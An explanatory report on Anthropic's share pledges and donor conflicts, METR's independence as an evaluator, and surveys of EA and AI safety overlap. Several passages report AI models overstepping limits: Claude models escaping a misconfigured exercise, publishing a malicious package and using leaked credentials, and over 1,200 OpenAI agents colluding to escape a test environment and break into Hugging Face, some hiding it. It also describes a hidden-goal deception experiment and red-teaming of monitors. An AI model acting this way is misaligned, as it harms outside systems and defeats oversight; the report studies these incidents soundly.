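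Under the staff scheme, employees pledge shares to charities they choose. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. If a longer-serving employee donates $1 million in shares, the charity receives $4 million in shares.

The table lists the main promises, valued at the offer price of $83 a share. TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at $23 billion when the shares cost about $95, which comes to about $20 billion at $83.

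| Promise | Value at $83 a share | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | Any founder can withdraw |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | Anthropic decides when and how to spend it |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Each employee has to follow through |
| Company's match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the staff gifts |

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. It says it has now dedicated roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

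Many donors use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that pays out grants on the donor's advice. An employee who puts shares into one can't take them back, but the money may take years to reach a working charity because the employee can leave it in the fund for as long as they like.

Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most of them must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* put one of the first large releases, of up to 1.7 billion shares, just after the annual results for 2026. Some staff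 already have cash, because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the staff money will go to EA organisations and AI safety research. Some employees have invited charities to the company's San Francisco offices for help with planning their giving, and several employees favour animal welfare. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money for such work. Some of the giving falls outside EA priorities. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

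### A charity that has to criticise its donors

Suppose a charity that tests AI models has a yearly budget of $10 million, including $6 million from Anthropic's staff and the company's match. One early employee owns $20 million in shares and gives the charity $500,000 worth each year. The company adds three times as much, bringing the total to $2 million. The charity then finds that Anthropic's newest model is less safe than the company has claimed, and its director expects publishing the finding to lower the share price by 5%. These numbers are invented.

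A 5% fall would cost the donor nearly $1 million on her remaining shares. If staff kept giving the same number of shares, the charity would lose $300,000 a year, which it could survive. But if the donor took offence and stopped giving, the charity would lose her $500,000 and the $1.5 million match, which together make up a fifth of its budget.

The donor doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the director can make the same calculation. But the donor may welcome the report. Many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they feared what AI could do, and someone who works on safety has good reason to want outsiders to find what her colleagues missed.

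Donors can also influence criticism by choosing which groups to fund. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from AI companies would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expects little of the money to reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She has a motive to think so, and a funder could reject PauseAI because it disagrees with the group's strategy, but outsiders couldn't tell which was the reason.

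Staff pledges and the company's match come to about $66 billion at the offer price. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $660 million a year, more than Manifund's estimate of the main funders' combined total for 2025.

### How to protect the critics

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledged a difficulty with this on LessWrong, where he wrote that many Anthropic employees move in AI safety circles and could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A charity that immediately sells the shares it is given has no financial interest in the narrow sense, but it still needs the goodwill of donors who have one.

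In 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes the worry that they might steer grants to make themselves richer. But anyone who cares about the non-profit's causes still has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise, because the non-profit would then have more to give away.

Employees could also give through Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy or another adviser that pools donations and chooses the recipients. The charity in the example would then not know which donor it had upset, and no single employee could cut off its funding. But the adviser would still have to keep its donors happy, and a few advisers might end up deciding which critics get funded.

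A charity could instead limit how much it takes from people at one company. If the charity above adopted the 20% cap that GiveWell applies to Coefficient's share of its running costs, it could accept only $2 million from Anthropic's staff, including matching donations, and would have to find the other $4 million elsewhere. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. But other funders often have similar conflicts. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic. The Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which have no particular connection to EA, bought Anthropic shares in 2024, and Omidyar also funds a group that helps companies make their AI products safer.

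Donors could do more by giving several years of funding at once, with no right to take it back. A charity with three years of income in the bank can publish what it finds and look for new donors before the money runs out. Such funding seems the most useful protection for groups that test AI models, especially if they also name their large donors. It would not help groups like PauseAI, which may never get a first gift.

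### Why Anthropic says it builds powerful AI

Anthropic's founders argue that the best way to keep powerful AI safe is to develop it first, with safety in mind (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*). Part of their reasoning is that some dangers may appear only in advanced models, so a laboratory without such models can't study them.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Hubinger wanted to train a version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and see whether the deception survived. Kaplan warned him that it might disappear, because deception is inefficient. If so, developers would already have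 a method that removes this kind of deception, without having known that it did.

Dario Amodei also hopes Anthropic's size will help him change how the rest of the industry behaves, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. The company calls AI capability and safety "mutually reinforcing" in its listing documents, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

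### The case that EA ideas made the company more careful

Effective altruists had argued for years that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves serious effort. People who believed this held senior posts at Anthropic from the start, when acting on that belief offered little commercial reward. They funded research on deceptive models and set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which lets outsiders choose directors, before any investor or regulator required it. A founder who cared only about money would have had no reason to create the Trust or to promise to give away 80% of his shares.

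Anthropic also gives safety researchers somewhere to go when they lose faith in a rival. Jan Leike, formerly of FHI, left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. If companies are going to build the most capable models anyway, it is better that one of them employs people like Leike and lets them publish their findings.

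### The case that they excused a race

Counterfactual reasoning can justify almost anything in a race. If others will build dangerous AI whatever a company does, then building it too seems to add little harm, and any good the company does along the way counts in its favour. Every competitor can reason this way, and each new one pushes the others to move faster, which produces the kind of race that FHI's researchers had modelled.

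Critics can find plenty of support in Anthropic's prospectus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company warns investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly, and that its own precautions may fail. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

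The promised donations could make this worse. At the offer price, a decision that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would also cut the founders' planned gifts by about $11 billion. Someone who thinks in expected value could count that loss as children who will die of malaria, and weigh those deaths against a small and uncertain gain in safety. Effective altruism was supposed to make people take remote dangers seriously, but this reasoning could give well-meaning people a reason not to slow down. The incentive now exists, though there is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic has argued this way.

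### How much was due to effective altruism

Both cases probably give EA ideas too much of the credit or blame. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led work on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and wrote most of the charter that commits the company to developing AI safely. He was therefore building the most advanced models and worrying about their safety before Anthropic existed. There were also strong commercial reasons to start a company, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

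EA's influence is clearest in the founders' giving and in the choice of the first trustees. It is less clear in the decision to build powerful models, since people with no interest in EA made the same decision at OpenAI and Google. Critics who say Anthropic is racing have the stronger evidence, because the company describes the competition in its own prospectus. Its defenders could still be right that the race would be more dangerous without Anthropic, but that depends on what the other companies would have done.

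As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against a wider good, but experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say it has wide freedom to decide how to measure that good. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit costs the company money. Deciding whether to delay a profitable model while rivals released theirs would be such a test, and Anthropic's employees would be deciding whether to reduce the value of their own gifts.

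## Whether METR can be independent of the companies it evaluates

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In September 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Within days, conservative commentators argued that METR's ties to effective altruism made it unfit to judge Anthropic.

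### From the Alignment Research Center to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a project that Beth Barnes led inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to *Updates*, METR's list of its posts, the project announced in September 2023 that it was leaving ARC, and became a separate non-profit called METR that December.

Most of METR's research measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. In 2025 it found that the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?* METR also reviews companies' safety claims and tests whether the companies' monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

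METR had little independence in its first evaluations, which covered GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the EA Forum, explains that METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and it asked people not to say it had "audited" either model.

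### The agreement with Anthropic

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside firm. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. According to Anthropic's own assessment, fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

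Anthropic had first called three of the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it decided instead that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that let them carry on with the task. Its first account was therefore too generous to its own product, which is a good reason to want outside investigators. The prospect of an investigation had already helped, since Anthropic came across the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

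The agreement gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and access to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it could still refuse an extension.

These terms cover much of what METR had asked for in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR said then that investigators needed complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By 5 November, about eight weeks after the agreement, METR had not listed a report on the four incidents among its posts.

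### What the critics claim

The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) concludes that METR "is not as independent as advertised". The article relies on the New York Post for Christiano's past with Dario Amodei, Barnes's student ties to EA, and the number of METR staff who came from Oxford. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, compares evaluators like METR to the early "censorship industry". It also objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, but that has no bearing on whether METR tests AI models properly.

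Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by Substack writer Kevin Bass that drew nearly five million views. Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to pay for the organisation that judges Anthropic's models. Protos had not checked the claim.

These charges concern different kinds of independence. An evaluator might take no money from a company, have no staff with personal ties to people there, or not share the company's outlook. METR is most independent financially and least independent in its outlook.

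### Who pays METR

METR answers the charge about money with its funding rules. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies building the most advanced models, so it can't take any of the billions that Anthropic staff are about to give away.

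The rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR was to study whether AI systems can act autonomously, while the research organisation RAND studied their misuse, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). On its website, METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, none of which is an EA funder. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

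AI companies give METR a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for at least some of these itself. But it couldn't buy access to unreleased models or private transcripts from a company that didn't want to provide them.

METR's published rule also covers companies and their employees but doesn't mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR names as a supporter. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $120,000 from Tallinn through the fund, plus $428,000 in matching money, though it marks the entry as needing attention. Together they are less than 1% of what METR raised in six months of 2026. METR could lose that much without difficulty, and could easily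 extend the rule to large shareholders.

Bass's claim about Moskovitz is harder to support. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit. Protos reports a Forbes estimate that the stake was up to 0.8% of the company, which could have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that it brought him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. METR names neither Coefficient nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, among its funders. Its list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, so some of the couple's money may reach METR indirectly. But Bass's argument depends on METR having received a substantial grant, and there is no public evidence of one.

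### Christiano, Barnes and Cotra

The critics are right that Christiano once lived and worked with Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in 2017, when it gave its grant to OpenAI. The critics could have put more emphasis on a later tie. In September 2023, Anthropic named Christiano as one of the trustees who choose some of its directors, while METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded. That was a real conflict of interest, but it lasted only a few months. METR left ARC that December, and Christiano left the trust in April 2024, more than two years before METR agreed to investigate Anthropic.

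Barnes's tie is to effective altruism rather than to Anthropic. In posts on the EA Forum, she has addressed members of the movement as possible donors, and she told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she was a big fan of it. The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, says she founded an EA society in Exeter in 2015. If so, she moved from community building to direct work, as many people in the field have. None of this gives her a reason to protect Anthropic in particular.

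Ajeya Cotra has the most important tie for the Anthropic investigation. METR lists her on its technical staff, and The Stanford Review names her as an author of its August report on OpenAI's agents. She previously forecast AI progress at Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for much of that time, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. If Cotra took part in the Anthropic investigation, she could be judging her former boss's work.

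METR says it will reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. The report on the four incidents will be a good test. It should list who worked on it, which of them had friends or former colleagues at Anthropic, and who recused themselves.

The Blaze's point about Oxford is much weaker, because most people who study or work there have nothing to do with FHI or CEA, the two organisations Oxford housed. The Stanford Review says that one METR researcher, Hjalmar Wijk, worked at FHI. That is a closer tie to EA, but it is not a tie to Anthropic.

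### Shared beliefs and unwelcome findings

METR isn't neutral about whether advanced AI is dangerous. It warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and Anthropic's founders started their company partly because they feared the same thing. An evaluator that shares a company's view of which risks matter may also miss the risks that the company misses.

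Fear of AI could make METR either more lenient or harsher towards the companies it evaluates. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is the most careful company might give it the benefit of the doubt, while one who thinks all such companies are reckless has good reason to look for faults. Critics disagree about which way METR leans. Bass finds its reviews of Anthropic suspiciously positive, while The Stanford Review accuses it of helping to frighten the public about the whole industry.

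METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to enable a catastrophe through sabotage, but thought several of the company's supporting claims were weak. METR was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that the model could not yet automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR found too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

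METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times, which a sceptic could cite as evidence against its independence. But METR also published the mistake in Anthropic's survey, which an evaluator that wanted to please the company would probably not have done. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response, and still advised readers to consult the original, more critical review.

METR's 2026 tests of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI do not suggest that it goes easier on Anthropic. Early in the year a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found several new vulnerabilities at each company. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in its Frontier Risk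 Report, which looked at how far agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions and whether they had tried to hide it.

The report on OpenAI was the most embarrassing for a company. On 26 August METR and Redwood published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Stanford Review, the 91-page report covered more than 1,200 agents that had worked together to escape their test environment and get into outside systems.

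A commenter on LessWrong still refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could have withdrawn its cooperation if it disliked what the investigators wrote, and it can refuse them access next time or stop supplying free tokens. The commenter added that the investigators knew and acknowledged this. This objection is more serious than the one about EA because it would apply equally to an evaluator with no connection to the movement.

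Confidentiality makes METR's self-restraint harder to detect. METR sorts what it learns into six levels, from public to information that only some of its own staff may see, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). AI companies could hardly share their secrets without such protection. But when METR leaves something out, readers can't tell whether it was keeping a secret or trying to preserve its relationship with a company.

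### How financial auditors handle the same problem

Accountants have worked on this problem for much longer. A listed company in the United States pays its own auditor, a more direct conflict of interest than any the critics allege about METR. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress tightened the rules for auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | METR |
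|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company pays | Takes nothing for risk assessments |
| Whether a review happens | The law requires one every year | The company can refuse access |
| Personal interests | People on the audit and their immediate families can't own the company's shares | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest |
| Other work for the company | Can't design its financial systems | Has advised developers on their safety policies |
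| Ending the relationship | The company must announce it and report any serious disagreement | The company can decline the next review |

METR is stricter than auditors about payment, but it has much less protection against a company that stops cooperating. An auditor that can't get the records it needs can refuse to approve the accounts, which would alarm investors and regulators. If an AI company turned METR away, the public might never find out.

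Advising developers also raises a concern about METR's independence. METR helped develop the idea of tying a company's safeguards to what its models can do, and many developers now have policies of that kind. When METR reviews a risk report written under such a policy, it is partly judging an approach it helped create. Financial audit rules prevent this conflict by keeping auditors out of the design of the systems they inspect.

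The lead auditor of a listed company must also step aside after five years, so that familiarity doesn't make them lenient. AI evaluators may soon need a similar rule. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They would see far more than METR usually does, but they would also spend months among the people they were judging.

Financial auditors often have the same training as their clients, and some clients' finance directors used to be auditors. No audit rule requires the two to hold different beliefs, but auditors follow common standards and a public board inspects their work. AI evaluation has no equivalent, so METR's readers have to rely more on its judgement. A second evaluator with different assumptions could help. The AI Security Institute already does its own testing, and it reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos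 5 took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But the institute also gives METR money, so the two aren't fully separate.

### Effective altruism as a political label

On 27 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of using the language of effective altruism as a cover for trying to dictate terms to the military. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic said it would challenge this in court.

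Hegseth turned a contract dispute into one about loyalty by using the effective altruism label, but neither of Anthropic's conditions depends on effective altruism. Plenty of people who have never heard of the movement object to mass surveillance, and Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that current AI is not reliable enough for them.

The Defense Department's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" reflects a real disagreement. Effective altruists usually count everyone's wellbeing equally, whereas nationalists think a government, and perhaps its citizens, owe more to their own country. The Blaze draws on this disagreement when it calls METR's values "globalist". But that label doesn't show whether METR's tests are accurate, and American patriots have as much reason as anyone to want to know whether an AI model will attack the wrong computer.

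People have also used the label to make different criticisms. Hegseth used it in February against Anthropic for putting limits on its customer, and commentators used it in September to argue that METR was too close to Anthropic to hold the company to account.

### Shared funders and the claim of a coordinated campaign

The Stanford Review goes further and alleges that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign for a government-enforced slowdown of AI. In its account, they used the attack on Hugging Face to set off a series of events. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. METR and Redwood published their report a month later. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

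Most of the evidence is grants and past jobs. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with the open letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, used to work at Longview, and Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Stanford Review also counts EA Forum accounts as evidence, though anyone can open one.

Shared funding is weak evidence of coordination in a field with so few donors. Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the main funders' money in 2025, so two AI safety groups may well share a funder even if they have never spoken. Some links are even weaker. The Stanford Review points out that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022 and Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025.

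The evidence about Coxon is better because it concerns what people did. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning on X from an account less than a week old. Encode's general counsel was one of three people who reposted the warning within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and Encode's lawyer may have known what was coming. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first. The timing also doesn't connect Coxon to METR or to Amodei, whose company he accused of "gambling with our lives".

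The Stanford Review prints no reply from the people it accuses, but some of them had explained themselves in public. The open letter credited Guidelight and Encode and described them as independent, so their involvement was public. Coxon said he spoke out because the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more achievable.

The timing also has a simpler explanation. People who had feared an incident like this for years were likely to respond quickly when one happened, and in similar ways, because they had read the same arguments. They could look organised even if nobody was giving instructions. A grant to pay for the whole campaign, or messages in which METR, Coxon and Amodei's staff agreed on dates, would be evidence of a plan, but The Stanford Review has published neither.

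## How far the two communities overlap, in surveys and outside studies

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how many AI safety researchers are effective altruists. Surveys of effective altruists show that many favour work on AI. The best-known survey of safety researchers reached people mostly through a forum that effective altruists also read. Scholars outside both groups have studied how safety researchers judge evidence and whom they write papers with. Some critics in AI ethics, the field that studies bias, discrimination and other present harms of AI, argue that effective altruism has pushed AI research in a dangerous direction.

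### Effective altruists who favour AI safety

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) has the best recent figures on effective altruists. About 1,850 people rated how much of the available resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to "top priority". AI risk was a top priority for 35% of them and global health and poverty for 30%. About 70% rated each of these two causes at or near the top of the scale. In 2015 global health was well ahead of every other cause, and the ratings for AI have risen steadily since.

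AI has not pushed everything else off the list. At least half of respondents thought that every cause in the survey deserved significant resources, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Those who considered themselves highly engaged in EA allocated 38.9% to longtermist causes, while the less engaged allocated 29.7%. For causes that help people in the near term, the figures were 29.6% and 45.8%. If highly engaged people are also more likely to fill in a long survey, the headline figure overstates how much the movement as a whole favours AI. But highly engaged people probably also run most of the movement's organisations, so their views have more effect on what it does.

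Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents to the survey Zach Robinson cited had changed their main cause after joining the movement. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The second group was a little under a quarter of all respondents, so some of the overlap with AI safety arose inside the movement.

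A reader of the 2024 results asked whether people might favour AI work only because they expected a disaster within ten years. The survey team answered that respondents who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes. This doesn't settle the question, because the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who feared only for people alive today could well have chosen it. Respondents were divided on longtermism itself, with one cluster agreeing that the very long-term future matters most and another disagreeing.

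These figures measure which causes people favour, so a nurse who thinks AI should be the movement's top priority counts towards the 35% as much as someone who tests AI models for a living.

### Safety researchers and the forums they read

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran separate surveys of about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on the first group, and a companion post, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, adds the second.

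The two surveys sound like a way to measure overlap, but AE Studio designed the EA one for people who were not doing technical alignment work. Effective altruists who did such work belonged in the other survey, and the published results don't give their share of it. What the surveys can show is how people on the two sides differ:

| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 250 | About 125 |
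| Men for each woman | About 2 | Almost 9 |
| Age of the majority | Over 30 | Under 30 |
| Politically progressive | About 80% | About 55% |

The effective altruists were also less keen on AI risk as a cause than they thought their community was. On average, they rated its promise at 3.84 out of 5 but predicted that others would rate it at 4.43. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and they expected over 40% to agree. AE Studio took this as a sign that effective altruists misjudge one another. Part of the gap may come from the survey's design, though, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, including alignment researchers, whom the survey had left out.

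The wording of the survey questions also matters. A commenter on the results pointed out that people may call a small, undeveloped cause "promising" while thinking that a large, established one should have priority. This may help explain why AI ranked below global health and animal welfare in AE Studio's survey but level with global health in the EA Survey, where the question was about resources. AE Studio replied that it based its conclusion about longtermism mainly on two direct statements about longtermist causes.

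Recruitment is the larger problem in estimating how many safety researchers are effective altruists. Berg and colleagues found nearly all their alignment researchers by posting on LessWrong. They gave $40 to charity for each eligible response, which AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers* presented as a good return on 10 to 20 minutes of a researcher's time. That offer appeals most to people who already care about those charities.

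Invented numbers can show how far such a sample could mislead. Suppose 400 of 1,000 safety researchers read the forum, and 240 of those readers consider themselves effective altruists, compared with 60 of the 600 who don't read it. The true share is 30%, but a survey that reaches only readers will find 60%, even if they all respond. If the effective altruists among them are twice as likely to respond as the other readers, it will find 75%.

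Berg and colleagues list more than twenty organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and METR, but one forum reader at Meta doesn't represent Meta's safety staff. Counting signers of the 10% Pledge, by contrast, undercounts effective altruists, because many have never signed.

The overlap also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the simple view that any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. On that view, someone who studies racial bias in hiring software is a safety researcher. The paper argues that this view conflicts with how many people and organisations in the field talk about AI safety. Effective altruists are probably a small minority of safety researchers under the broad definition, but a much larger share of those who work on preventing catastrophe.

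### A shared way of judging claims

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a group with common values and common methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of the community's activities: forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

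Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The student then realises that the community that influenced these choices is also influencing what companies, universities and governments think about AI.

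Other parts of the field's history show how this could affect people's judgement. An author who posts on a forum can get detailed criticism within hours, but mostly from readers with the same starting assumptions. A forecast turns a guess into a number that others can plan around, as 80,000 Hours did with the prospect of AGI by 2030. Whoever pays for a prize decides which question matters and what counts as a good answer, as the FTX Future Fund's staff did with theirs. Employers who rely on recommendations from people they trust will tend to hire people who have learned to argue the same way.

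*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, helps explain why these habits developed. Their "sector" consists of the people and organisations that use private philanthropy to reduce extreme risks from AI. Environmental donors can measure water quality or count animals, but grantmakers in this sector have no past human extinctions to learn from, so they look for indirect signs of progress. Which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about how AI will develop. The early funders also had to choose people without the usual credentials, because universities did not yet teach the subject.

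Campos and Schiff think the rationalists' influence partly explains why other scholars have called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Their chapter is more useful on culture than on factual details. It dates the founding of FHI to 2003 instead of 2005 and wrongly calls OpenAI a subsidiary of Microsoft.

"Monoculture" is too strong if it means that everyone agrees. Campos and Schiff describe bitter disagreements about whether OpenAI and Anthropic make the world safer, and whether Open Philanthropy should have given OpenAI $30 million. But critics and defenders of that grant both argued about its counterfactual impact, so they shared a standard for judging it, as we would expect in an epistemic community.

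The EA Survey offers some independent support. Respondents who gave AI a high priority were more likely to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Holden Karnofsky similarly decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise on AI risk. Distrusting experts can be reasonable when they haven't studied a question, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to correct a group's mistakes.

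*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their limitations. Navaie classified all the papers himself and calls the exercise a pilot for a larger study. The measure is also limited because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt. A fairer test would look for replications published a few years after each paper, and do the same for ordinary machine learning papers.

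Some people sympathetic to AI safety share the concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, so this criticism comes from inside the network. One reader wrote in Transformer's comments that safety researchers talk mainly to each other and so struggle to explain their work to anyone else.

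Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community works but don't say how many safety researchers belong to it. Someone can publish on making AI models more robust without reading LessWrong. The account fits careers that began in an EA student group or at FHI much better than those that began in an ordinary computer science department.

### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

The evidence on whom safety researchers work with is better. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper "mixed" if it used terms from both lists, and labelled authors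 the same way based on all their papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, and that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to 90.7%.

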